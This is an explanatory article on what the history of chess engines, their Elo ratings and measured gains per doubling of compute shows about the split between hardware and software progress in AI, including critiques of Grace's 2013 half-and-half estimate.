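# Chess engine history as evidence about algorithmic progress in AI

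## Chess engines, Elo ratings and effective compute

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. Programmers have written chess engines since the 1950s, and enthusiasts have kept rating lists of them for decades. Both the engines and the computers that ran them improved enormously in that time. People who forecast AI have used this record to study how much of the gain in playing strength came from faster computers and how much from better software. The same question matters much more for AI, where it is much harder to answer directly.

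### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search builds a branching tree of positions from the legal moves in the current position, the opponent's possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. It has to stop long before most games would end, so the evaluation function gives each position at the tips of the tree a number, often in fractions of a pawn, that estimates which side stands better. The engine then works back from the tips, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for that player, and plays the move with the highest resulting score. Each position it examines is a node, and nodes per move is a common measure of how much computing an engine uses to choose a move.

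A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so a tree ten levels deep (a level is one move by one player) has about 30^10, or 590 trillion, positions at the bottom. Engines avoid most of that work with alpha–beta pruning, a technique from the 1950s. Once the engine finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it drops that move. This never changes which move the engine chooses. If the engine looks at the best moves first, the count falls to roughly its square root, about 24 million.

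Even with pruning, each extra level multiplies the work. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate by the computer chess authors David Levy and Monty Newborn that an engine needs about six times the speed to search one level deeper. This is close to the factor expected with pruning, the square root of 30, or about 5.5. At six times per level, doubling the speed adds roughly four tenths of a level. The extra depth helps because evaluation functions are crude. A function that scores a position wrongly in the middle of an exchange of pieces will usually score it correctly once the search runs past the end of the exchange.

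Better software can improve either part, with an evaluation that misjudges fewer positions or a search that spends fewer nodes on hopeless moves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. The leading engine today is the free program Stockfish. Its team's release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026) describe it as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

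### Elo ratings

The usual measure of an engine's strength is its Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for human players, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. It predicts results from the difference D between two players' ratings. In the form that appears in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), with the stronger player's lead as D, the formula is:

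expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so the expected score is the average number of points per game. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 64%. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 gives about 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The formula doesn't specify the mix of wins, draws and losses, so an expected score of 75% could mean three wins and one loss in every four games, or half wins and half draws.

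The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention. *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (University at Buffalo, 2024) explains that the US Chess Federation already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo wanted a player one class above an opponent to score about 75%. Using 400 in the formula gives 76%, which was close enough.

Only the differences between Elo ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to every player on a list would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating of 3,500 on one engine list therefore need not match 3,500 on another, and neither is directly comparable with the 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen reached on FIDE's list of human players, because the ratings come from separate pools of games. Within one pool, a rating gain can be converted into an expected score. In tests against version 18, Stockfish 19 (2026) gained up to 44 points, which corresponds to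 an expected score of about 56% for the newer version. The formula fits real games only approximately (FIDE had to compress its human ratings in March 2024 to bring results back into line with its tables), but it is good enough to start from when comparing engines on the same list.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Elo points show that an engine got better without showing why. To separate the causes, forecasters hold one thing constant. When it published Grace's report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) defined algorithmic progress as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware". One can also turn this round, fix the performance and ask how much less computing it now takes. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They found that matching AlexNet, a well-known network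 from 2012, took 44 times less training compute by 2019. (Compute is the amount of calculation used, whether to choose a move, to run a model or to train one.)

According to the Stockfish 17 release notes, a user who upgraded from version 14 could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. On the same machine, this means that software improvements alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of at least six.

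Such a factor is called the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for measuring it in AI models, and the procedure is easily adapted to chess engines. The old and new engines each run with the same amount of compute, C, and the new one plays better. The old engine is then given more compute until it plays as well as the new one did with C. If it needs C′ to do so, the gain is C′/C. For example, if the old engine needs five times the compute to catch up, the software improvement was worth a factor of five. In the paper, C is the compute used to train a model, while for a chess engine it is normally the compute used to choose a move. This difference matters when applying a number from one field to the other.

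The compute-equivalent gain from a new method can depend on how much compute one starts with. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Alpha–beta pruning shows why a single number may not be enough. With 30 legal moves per position and ideal move ordering, pruning saves a factor of about 900 in a search four levels deep and about 24 million in a search ten levels deep. Measuring the gain from this same algorithm on a 1950s computer and on a modern one would give very different rates of progress, and both would be right. A quoted compute-equivalent gain is always specific to some scale, even when that scale isn't stated.

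Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a new engine matches the old one's strength with a quarter of the compute, and also runs on a machine twice as fast. The software contributes a factor of four and the hardware a factor of two, so effective compute rises eightfold. The old engine would need a machine eight times as fast as the original to match the new one's strength.

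Because the factors multiply, their shares only make sense when counted in doublings. In this example software supplied two doublings and hardware one, so software's share is two thirds. Hernandez and Brown's figures for AI give hardware the larger share. They estimated that the effective compute available to the largest training runs grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 300,000, which leaves a factor of 25 for software. Software therefore supplied between four and five of the almost 23 doublings.

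### Why forecasters want the split

Growth in chips may slow, so it matters how much past progress depended on them. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If hardware per dollar and investment both stopped growing, effective compute would still triple every year, provided algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

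Software progress might also slow if compute growth slows, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model which assumes that experimental compute is the only input that matters for software progress. In the long run, software efficiency in this model grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore halves the long-run growth rate of software efficiency. The assumption is strong, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it is contestable. But the model shows that forecasters cannot predict what happens when hardware progress stops from the historical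 split between hardware and software alone, because they also need to know what was driving the software progress.

The split also matters if AI systems take over the work of improving AI software. They could then speed up their own development on existing computers, without waiting for new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which makes better AI, but researchers pick the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. The research group Epoch AI wrote in a 2026 issue of its newsletter that progress accelerates if doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, and that otherwise the feedback dies out. Since this scenario holds the stock of computers fixed, only the software part of past progress is relevant to it.

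Grace began from the same concern. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably take between half a year and five years to become twice as good, one might expect an intelligence explosion to take about that long. But she did not put much weight on the raw rates, because superhuman AI researchers would probably be more productive than human ones, there could be far more of them, and investment would probably rise. She wanted to know how much better an algorithm gets when people put more work into it.

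### Why chess

The data on algorithmic progress in AI itself are poor, because developers often do not publish how much compute they used in training, and tests go out of date before they can show a long trend. Hernandez and Brown note that computers took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but nine months on GLUE, a language test. Epoch AI's survey found published estimates of yearly software progress in language models ranging from around 1.1 times to 300 times, which is wide enough to fit almost any forecast.

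Chess has a much longer record. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson et al., 2022) includes data on chess programs going back to the one Alex Bernstein wrote at IBM in 1957. The later decades have proper rating lists. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list from 1984 to 2018, which is based on thousands of games between programs on standard hardware at tournament speeds. The goal of winning at chess also stayed the same throughout, and programs never became so good that anyone had to replace the test.

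Old engines can also still play. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that uses this. The default proposal was to measure how little compute a recent Stockfish needs to beat the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer world championship, with Fritz on the old hardware, and how much compute Fritz needs to beat Stockfish on the new hardware. One reader replied that they had got a 1998 version of Fritz to run on a modern Windows machine "with some headache". The equivalent for language models would be to train an old design again at today's scale, which costs vastly more than getting an old chess engine to run.

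To answer the question about research effort, forecasters also need a record of the work that went in, and most fields lack a good one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent, regular data on software research as the exception. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared computer chess with computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, and judged chess to have the best data of the five.

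This evidence doesn't show that chess is typical. Christiano says it is not the domain most relevant to future AI, and one reader objected that a problem with an unusually long history is almost by definition one where progress was unusually slow. Grace worried about the opposite bias. People tend to improve what they can easily measure, so progress in fields that are easy to measure may overstate progress elsewhere. Chess is one of the easiest fields to measure, so this bias could apply to her own estimate that hardware accounted for about half of the gain in chess.

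## How the half-hardware, half-software estimate was made

Grace estimated that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and that hardware may have supplied about half of the gain. She used ratings and test results that other people had published, rather than running engines herself, to judge how many points hardware improvements alone would have added. She called the evidence on hardware "very noisy" and described her report as a collection of first glances.

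The total gain in chess ratings is much better established than its split between hardware and software. The rating of the leading program on the Swedish (SSDF) list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. The evidence for earlier decades comes from an article by L. Stephen Coles and a chart of estimated ratings that Luke Muehlhauser put together in 2011. Coles calculated in 1994 that the best programs had gained roughly 40 points a year since 1960.

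### The subtraction

Grace could rarely find out how much work had gone into a program. Even when one person wrote an engine, she couldn't tell how much of their time it took, or how many of the ideas came from other people. Hardware was easier, because its rate of improvement is roughly public knowledge and she could often assume that programmers used the best machines of the day. So she proposed taking the total progress and subtracting an approximate contribution from hardware:

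software gain per year = total gain per year − (Elo per doubling × hardware doublings per year)

The software estimate is the Elo gain that remains after subtracting the hardware estimate, so if the hardware estimate is ten points too high, the software estimate is ten points too low. The split therefore depends almost entirely on Elo per doubling, the number of points an engine gains when its computer becomes twice as fast.

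Her oldest evidence on this came from Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson worked on in the 1970s. Thompson played versions of Belle against each other, trying to rule out every difference except speed. Each extra level of search added around 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Above 2,000, or about seven levels, the gains got smaller, and Newborn found a similar slowdown when he repeated the study at greater depths. Using Levy and Newborn's estimate that one more level takes six times the speed, or about 2.6 doublings, 200 points a level comes to about 77 points a doubling. But the best programs reached 2,000 around 1980, so most of the record lies in the range where this figure is too high. (The gain per doubling keeps falling as engines get more compute.)

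Levy and Newborn nevertheless argued that 200 points a level held in practice. They pointed out that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for each extra level that faster hardware allowed. Grace found this implausible, since it would leave almost no room for software progress in those years.

To confirm that software makes a difference, she turned to the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rate engines on equivalent hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated 2,892, and the later Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102, a gap of 210 points (she gives 204). The highest-rated engine using the same number of processors, a version of Komodo, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone over the seven years to 2013. But virtually all of this progress seems to have come in one jump, so she did not think the rate applied to the longer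 record.

Grace's last piece of evidence was the SSDF's 2008 change of test machines, which doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system. The average program's rating rose by 120 points. From the Rybka ratings, she estimated that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points and that the 64-bit system adds about 30. Quadrupling the cores is two doublings, so it should add 60 to 120 points. Subtracting that and the 30 points for the 64-bit system from 120 leaves between -30 and 30 points for the doubling of processor speed. She gives the range as 0 to 30.

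Her numbers are not very close to the folklore on chess forums, though she said they were. The folklore gave 60 points for doubling processor speed, which is twice the top of her range, and 40 for doubling the number of processors. With those figures and her 30 points for the 64-bit system, the predicted gain would have been 170 points, not 120. Her calculation also leaves out memory, and the new machines had eight times as much.

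Grace did not write out the final subtraction, so the table below is our own calculation from her inputs. It assumes that computers double in speed every 18 months, or two thirds of a doubling a year.

| Evidence on hardware | Elo per doubling | Hardware's part of 50 points a year | Left for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, below a rating of 2,000 | 77 | 52 | none |
| Forum folklore, processor speed | 60 | 40 | 10 |
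| Forum folklore, number of processors | 40 | 27 | 23 |
| SSDF change of machines, 2008 | 0–30 | 0–20 | 30–50 |

Hardware explains anywhere from none to all of the progress, depending on the row. Levy and Newborn's figure, in the top row, bothered her because at 77 points per doubling, hardware would account for the whole trend. An even split requires hardware to supply 25 points a year, or 37.5 per doubling, which is between the folklore figures and the SSDF estimate. Her evidence is therefore consistent with hardware supplying a third, half or three quarters of the progress. The split also depends on the doubling time. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the folklore figures would give hardware 20 to 30 points a year instead of 27 to 40.

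Other estimates of this kind gave different answers. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* uses tests that Bob Hyatt ran on his own engine, Crafty. On the same computer, a recent version was 360 points stronger than one from 15 years earlier. Hyatt's experiments suggested about 80 points per doubling of speed, and a thousandfold speed-up is ten doublings, so hardware should have added another 800. That makes software's share just under a third. However, the two parts add up to 1,160 points in 15 years, or 77 a year, well above the 50 a year on the SSDF list. At least one part is probably too large for engines in general, most likely the hardware part, because the calculation assumes that each of the ten doublings added the same 80 points.

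A contributor to *Hardware vs Software*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, argued that software had mattered more, based on the number of positions engines had to search. Engines in the early 1990s had an effective branching factor of 4, so each extra level of search multiplied the work by four. Better pruning had since cut this to 2. In a search 20 levels deep, that reduces the work by a factor of 4^20/2^20, or about a million, and the contributor doubted that hardware had sped up by that much since 1992. But as with alpha–beta pruning, the saving depends on the depth, and in a search ten levels deep it is only a factor of about a thousand.

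### The jump of 2008

In archived copies of the SSDF list from 2007 to 2012, all the progress at the top came in one jump around the end of 2008. The jump coincides with the move from a 1.2 GHz Athlon processor to a four-core 2.4 GHz machine, which suggests that hardware caused it, but also with a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, taking first place from Rybka 2.3.1. Ratings on the CCRL and another list, the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), jumped at about the same time without a change in hardware.

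Grace separated the two causes by comparing the lists. The SSDF's jump was about 120 points larger than the other lists', the same as the average SSDF program's gain on the new machines. She concluded that the new engine and the new hardware had each produced a large jump. This seems to me the right reading of the lists, though it would be hard to reach from the SSDF's top ratings alone. AI Impacts later measured the SSDF jump at about four years of normal progress and also attributed it partly to hardware and partly to software.

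The lists have other faults. The top CEGT ratings fell by about 200 points at the start of 2012, although every engine from 2011 was still available, so the organisers had presumably changed their method. Graham Banks of the CCRL told Grace that late jumps on that list most likely came from experiments with the rating method. A 200-point shift equals four years of progress at the usual rate, which matters little over four decades but can obscure any split between hardware and software over five years.

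The ratings she collected were flat after 2008, which puzzled her because programmers were crediting open-source engines with a burst of progress. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini was then the strongest, said he owed a great deal to two of these engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT. The plateau later ended, and the SSDF's top rating had reached 3,558 by July 2020, according to Grace's later page, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*.

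### Chess beside the other fields

Grace concluded that across her six domains, gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. This means algorithms supplied about a third to a half of the progress. The even split in chess is at the top of that range.

Results for Go and physics simulations look similar. Programs for the board game Go, which she grouped with chess, improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Each doubling of compute added about 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, and she again judged that hardware explained around half of the improvement. In physics simulations, charts from a 2004 report showed software and hardware contributing about equally.

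The remaining fields fit the summary less well. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers look for a way to make a set of true-or-false conditions all hold at once. In competitions between 2007 and 2011, on the same or similar machines, they improved by 5 to 15% a year. Hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months improves by 59% a year. Counted in doublings, the software gains in SAT were only about a tenth to three tenths as large as the hardware gains. In mixed integer programming, which covers planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, some solvers doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware, so their software gains were one and a half times as large as the hardware gains.

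For the last two fields, factoring and machine learning, she had no split between hardware and software. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time behind the records had also grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990. In machine learning she mostly recorded accuracy, which showed steeply diminishing gains. The range of 50 to 100% reasonably describes the middle of her evidence, but individual fields fall well outside it on both sides.

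### Which problems get counted

Grace warned that the problems people talk about may be the ones with unusually fast or slow progress. She advised readers to consider why someone had published a set of figures, and suspected that the examples in the physics report were chosen to win support for large simulations. She trusted competitions more than histories assembled afterwards. In her SAT data, for example, one of the problems that João Marques-Silva had collected to illustrate the field's rapid progress took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. That is a speedup of about 16,000 times in two years, on unknown hardware, compared with 5 to 15% a year in the competitions.

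When Grace's report came out in 2013, one reader wrote in an online discussion that chess and Go were not natural problems to pick, and were mainly of interest for showing what happens when a lot of work goes into a narrow problem. Another replied that the report had started "under the streetlight" because the data there had been the easiest to get.

In 2021, a commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* made the stronger objection that picking a field for its clean data also means picking steady progress. Chess gives a clean, steady line because nobody made a huge breakthrough in it. In some fields a single paper cuts the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, and in others nearly all the improvement comes from hardware. The commenter argued that chess is informative about AI only if there is some reason to think that AI is near chess on this spectrum.

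Christiano answered that he knew of very few such breakthroughs on problems people already cared about. He added that machine learning is also a slow accumulation of little tricks, and that someone who studies several fields will usually predict a new one better than someone who dismisses them all. The 2013 discussion includes one possible counterexample, a talk that reported a gain of 20 orders of magnitude in three years in verifiable computation, which lets a user check that another computer did a calculation correctly. Christiano's reply is a good reason to look at chess among other fields, but it gives much less support to taking a number from chess alone, because the objection is about how widely fields vary.

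Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, measured that variation on a far larger scale. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time method with one whose running time grew much more slowly. The share of families that had improved faster than hardware rose from 18% for problems with a thousand data points to 43% for problems with a billion. Sherry and Thompson concluded that estimates from a handful of case studies are unlikely to represent algorithms as a whole.

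However, their survey can't show where chess belongs. It covers only problems with exact answers, and Sherry and Thompson say that chess ratings are not strictly comparable. They count an improvement only when it changes how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem, and they treat a move from one exponential method to another as no effective improvement. Chess would do badly under these rules because a search tree still grows exponentially after alpha–beta pruning, however much work the pruning saves. An algorithm family can therefore show little improvement on their measure while programs get much better in practice. The rules also leave out the small refinements that make up much of the work on an engine, which helps explain why Sherry and Thompson found rare, large steps where Grace found mostly gradual progress.

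### How later writers used the figure

Forecasters were drawing on chess well before 2013, and Moravec (1998) gave hardware most of the credit for its progress. A figure in his book *Robot* showed computer chess rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He credited a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions, but "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. He did not try to separate the causes. He was interested in a scale for comparing computers with brains, on which the champion chess machine had about 3% of human processing power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and took Kasparov's match against the machine as support for the scale.

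Moravec also wrote that the computing power available to individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers spread their money over more and cheaper machines. Chess, he said, was the major visible exception. If he was right, faster computers can explain much of the progress in chess over those decades but little of the progress in the rest of AI. His chess ratings were also used in the later estimate, because Muehlhauser took many of the early points on his chart from *Robot* and Grace reprinted the chart.

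The economist Robin Hanson used a finding from an early draft of her report in a blog post, *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*. He treated the similarity between hardware and algorithmic progress as something to explain, for instance by better hardware letting researchers try more ideas. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* was more careful. It repeats the range of 50 to 100% "with low confidence", says that its authors had not recently examined the topic, and notes that the figures stop in 2013.

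Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, cited the range to support the broader claim that hardware and software had mattered roughly equally across many computing problems. They repeated the warning that the data are often noisy. But after also citing Sherry and Thompson, they concluded that better algorithms can matter as much as better hardware, or more, in many areas, whereas equal importance is the upper limit in Grace's figures. At the end of the paper, they omitted the warning and described their own result, a roughly equal split in image recognition, as consistent with prior work.

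Erdil and Besiroglu's result does not depend on hers, because they fitted a model to their own data on image classifiers. Software's share of the improvement ranged from 25% to 71%, depending on which two classifiers they compared, so a phrase like "roughly equal" can cover very different splits. They also describe chess in two different ways. They first cite a 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski and describe hardware as roughly twice as important as software, but later say that hardware generally accounts for slightly more of the progress in chess and other fields.

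Forecasters now also have estimates of algorithmic progress in language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that seem to agree, each finding that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, but argues that they describe entirely different things. The same caution applies to the even splits between hardware and software in chess, Go, physics and image recognition, because the people who produced them measured progress in different ways and chose their examples for different reasons.

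## Converting rating points into computing power

Chess records measure progress in rating points, but estimates for neural networks usually give a compute factor, such as the 44-fold gain in image recognition that Hernandez and Brown found. To compare the two, a forecaster has to turn points into compute. The usual method is to divide the rating gain from better software by Elo per doubling, which gives the number of doublings of compute that would have had the same effect:

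compute-equivalent gain = 2^(rating gain / Elo per doubling)

If a new version is 140 points stronger on the same machine, and each doubling of the machine's speed would have added 70 points to the old version, the software improvement was worth two doublings, or a fourfold increase in speed.

The formula treats Elo per doubling as a constant in the exponent, so halving that constant squares the estimated gain. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 post by the forum contributor hippke, Stockfish gained 379 points on the CCRL list between version 3 (2013) and version 13 (2021). At 70 points per doubling, a figure that chess forums have long quoted, this is 5.4 doublings, or a 43-fold gain. At 35 points per doubling, it is 10.8 doublings, or about 1,800-fold. Over the eight years, the compute needed for a given strength therefore halved about every 18 months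 by the first estimate and about every nine months by the second.

Errors in the estimated Elo gain per doubling of compute matter more here than in Grace's subtraction, because lowering that estimate from 70 to 60 raises the compute factor from 43 to 80. Estimates of how much progress extra research effort produced can start from the same conversion, and any errors in it carry over to them.

### What a doubling is worth

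In an earlier post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke measured Elo per doubling by making Stockfish 8 (2016) play against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. Stockfish 8 had a CCRL rating of 3,302 when it played 40 moves in 15 minutes on an old Athlon processor, or about 17.5 million nodes per move. A computer ten times as fast needs only 2.24 seconds to search that many nodes, or 90 seconds for 40 moves, so the first match was 90 seconds against 45. Further matches kept halving the time, for 12 halvings in all, until the engine was searching only 4,300 nodes per move. Subtracting the points lost at each halving from 3,302 in turn gives a rating for each thinking time.

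Kai Laskos had already done a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a leading engine of about 2013, and posted the results in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*. The table shows them beside the Stockfish ladder. Houdini's node counts are slightly lower (the highest is 16,384 thousand) but close enough to compare.

| Thousand nodes per move | Stockfish 8 rating | Points lost in this halving | Houdini 3, points lost |
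|---|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3,302 | | |
| 8,738 | 3,288 | 14 | 68 |
| 4,369 | 3,268 | 20 | 78 |
| 2,185 | 3,240 | 28 | 79 |
| 1,092 | 3,205 | 35 | 93 |
| 546 | 3,097 | 108 | 115 |
| 273 | 3,030 | 67 | 134 |
| 137 | 2,977 | 53 | 136 |
| 68 | 2,802 | 175 | 156 |
| 34 | 2,716 | 86 | 179 |
| 17 | 2,439 | 277 | 208 |
| 8.5 | 2,238 | 201 | 237 |
| 4.3 | 1,903 | 335 | 280 |

Stockfish lost 97 points over the first four halvings of compute and 899 over the last four, although both are a 16-fold cut. The individual steps are noisy, because hippke played only 100 games per match at the highest compute levels, compared with 1,000 in the second half of the series. If four in five games at those levels were draws, the standard error of each match was about 15 points, so the true loss at the first step, measured at 14 points, could easily be zero or 40. But the standard error for the first four steps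 combined would be only about 30 points, too small to explain the gap between the measured loss of 97 points and the 280 expected at 70 points per doubling.

Laskos played 5,000 games per match at low node counts and 1,000 at high ones, and got a much smoother decline. The engines' losses are similar at the lowest node counts, where Houdini lost 904 points in four halvings. At the highest, Houdini lost 318, more than three times as many as Stockfish. This may reflect a real difference between the engines, or it may have to do with the openings. The command hippke published for running the matches doesn't load any, so the games presumably started from the normal starting position, from which strong engines usually draw.

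The folklore figure of 70 points per doubling fits only a small part of either column. It is about right for Stockfish 8 between 137,000 and 1.1 million nodes per move, and for Houdini 3 only at the highest node counts. When a reader asked about this, hippke replied that the figure was forum wisdom and "perhaps not the last word". Laskos found that Houdini's gain from doubling N nodes per move is roughly 18,100/(ln N)². The formula gives 313 points at 2,000 nodes and 71 at 8.2 million, where he measured 303 and 68.

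Each doubling of compute usually adds fewer rating points than the one before, but at low node counts it can add more. In a test described in the TalkChess thread *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes* (2018), going from 100 to 200 nodes per move gained only 40 points, while going from 6,250 to 12,500 gained 286. By 102 million nodes the gain had fallen to about 28, though that figure comes from just 100 games. With 200 nodes an engine presumably still blunders so often that the extra search rarely decides the game. The full curve of rating against compute is therefore S-shaped, and forecasters who use modern engines are mostly measuring its upper half.

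The curve also changes from version to version. Kominek (*The future of computer chess*, 2025) ran node-doubling matches for five versions of Stockfish. The largest gain from a single doubling rose from 100 points for Stockfish 1.31 to 319 for Stockfish 16, which reached that peak at very low node counts. With more time, the newer versions gain less than the older ones. *Useful data*, a page of measurements on the Stockfish project's wiki, includes a tournament of five-second games in which each version also played with 20% time odds. From unbalanced openings, the odds were worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15. So a value measured on one version may be wrong for the next, even on the same computer.

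Counting the doublings along a measured ladder gives a better conversion than dividing by an average. Going down 379 points from the top of the Stockfish 8 ladder takes 7.3 halvings of computing power, which makes the gain about 160-fold. On Houdini's ladder, the same drop takes 4.5 halvings, which makes it 23-fold. At the bottom of the Stockfish ladder, 379 points are worth little more than one doubling, or a factor of 2.3. Using 70 points per doubling for a strong engine with plenty of thinking time therefore tends to understate software progress, and using a figure from such an engine for the weaker programs of earlier decades overstates it.

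### Draws compress the scale

Some of the decline comes from the rating formula. Engines that rarely make a losing mistake draw most of their games, and a draw counts as half a point however much compute each side had. Suppose the stronger side wins 2% of the games and draws the rest. It scores 51%, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of seven points. These results would give the same gap whether the weaker side had half the stronger side's compute or a thousandth of it.

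The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. It calls this a convincing win, but the score of 58.5% corresponds to a gap of only about 60 rating points. Without the draws, the gap would be about 390 points.

Laskos's results show this happening as compute rises. Draws rose from 16% of games at the lowest node counts to 67% at the highest. Houdini gained 136 points from the seventh doubling but only 68 from the thirteenth. At the thirteenth, the side with more nodes still won 3.9 games for each one it lost, compared with 4.7 at the seventh, but far fewer games had a winner.

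Adam Hair found the same with the engine Gaviota, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. Between 2,000 and 128,000 nodes per move, the gain per doubling fell from 194 Elo points to 124. When he excluded draws, the gain fell only from 265 to 245. At least in this range, diminishing returns in chess are partly an artefact of how Elo counts draws. I would not call them entirely an artefact, because in Laskos's data the ratio of wins to losses also fell, from 11 at the first doubling to about 4.

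According to the Stockfish FAQ, top engines of similar strength now draw nearly every game from balanced openings, especially in longer games on powerful hardware. In a February 2026 test reported in the thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Stockfish 18 and Leela Chess Zero drew 73.2% of 3,000 games. Stockfish scored 50.7%, a lead of about five rating points. An older table on the Chessprogramming wiki gives lower draw rates, 31% on the CCRL's faster list and 37% on its slower one.

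Blass (2026) wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that doubling an engine's speed used to be worth about 70 rating points and is now worth almost nothing to the top engines. That may be close to true for long games from balanced openings, but the tests with unbalanced openings below show that it isn't true in general.

Dividing the rating gain from better software by the Elo gained per doubling of computing power gives software progress in equivalent doublings. Draws compress rating differences, so this estimate is biased downwards if the rating gain comes from recent games with many draws and the Elo per doubling comes from older games with fewer. If both come from games played under the same conditions, most of the bias cancels because draws shrink both numbers.

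### Unbalanced openings and game pairs

Testers reduce draws by starting from positions in which White has a clear advantage, ideally on the border between a draw and a win. The engines play each position twice, once with each colour, so a stronger engine can win with White and draw with Black. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, suggested in the discussion of Hair's data that from such borderline positions even a slightly better performance should affect the score.

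Pohl (2026), who publishes the most widely used unbalanced openings, tests Stockfish with 30 minutes per game plus five seconds per move. Even from these openings, 63.4% of his 39,000 games were draws. Black won 41 games and White won the rest. Recent versions still receive different ratings on his scale, with Stockfish 16 at 3,811 and Stockfish 19 at 3,905.

Draws have also become less common in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in 100 games in the 2018–19 season and 36 in the season that ended in April 2026. The engines got stronger over that period, which would normally lead to more draws, so the drop is probably due to sharper openings.

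Openings can also be too unbalanced. If White wins whichever engine plays it, each engine wins once and the pair of games ends 1–1, which again hides the difference between them. Pohl advises testers to choose milder openings if the draw rate falls below 45%. A rating gap therefore depends on the openings as well as the engines. Kaufman (2021), in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released*, warned that if some testers on a rating list use unbalanced openings and others use normal ones, the rating differences will largely depend on how many games each group plays.

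The measured rating gain can depend heavily on the openings used. In tests reported on the Stockfish wiki, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 from unbalanced openings, but only 72 points stronger from an ordinary set of three-move openings. Both tests used the same computers and allowed each side 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. At 70 points per doubling of computing power, the first result converts to a fivefold gain and the second to a twofold one.

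One remedy is to change how the games count. The wiki recommends a measure that it calls normalised game-pair Elo:

game-pair Elo = 100 × log₁₀((2 × W₂ + W₁) / (2 × L₂ + L₁))

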